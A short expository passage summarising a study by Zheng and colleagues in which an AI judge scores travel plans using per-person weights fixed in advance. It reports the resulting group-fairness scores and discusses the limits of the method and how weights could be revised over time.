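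Zheng and colleagues fix the weights before the judge reads any plan, giving more weight to people whose requirements are harder to meet. They then estimate each person's satisfaction separately and combine the estimates using these weights. They trained one model to write travel plans using the resulting scores and another using a single overall score from a judge. On a test of group fairness, the first model scored 49.8 and the second 46.4, compared with 48.1 before this training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed weights, because the two methods also estimate satisfaction differently.

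Fixed weights can still be unfair, because under this method someone could gain influence by listing more demands. People's needs will also change in a system that runs for years, so the evaluator may have good reason to revise the weights. An evaluator who keeps each person's score for each period can recalculate the earlier periods with the new weights and still compare them with later ones.
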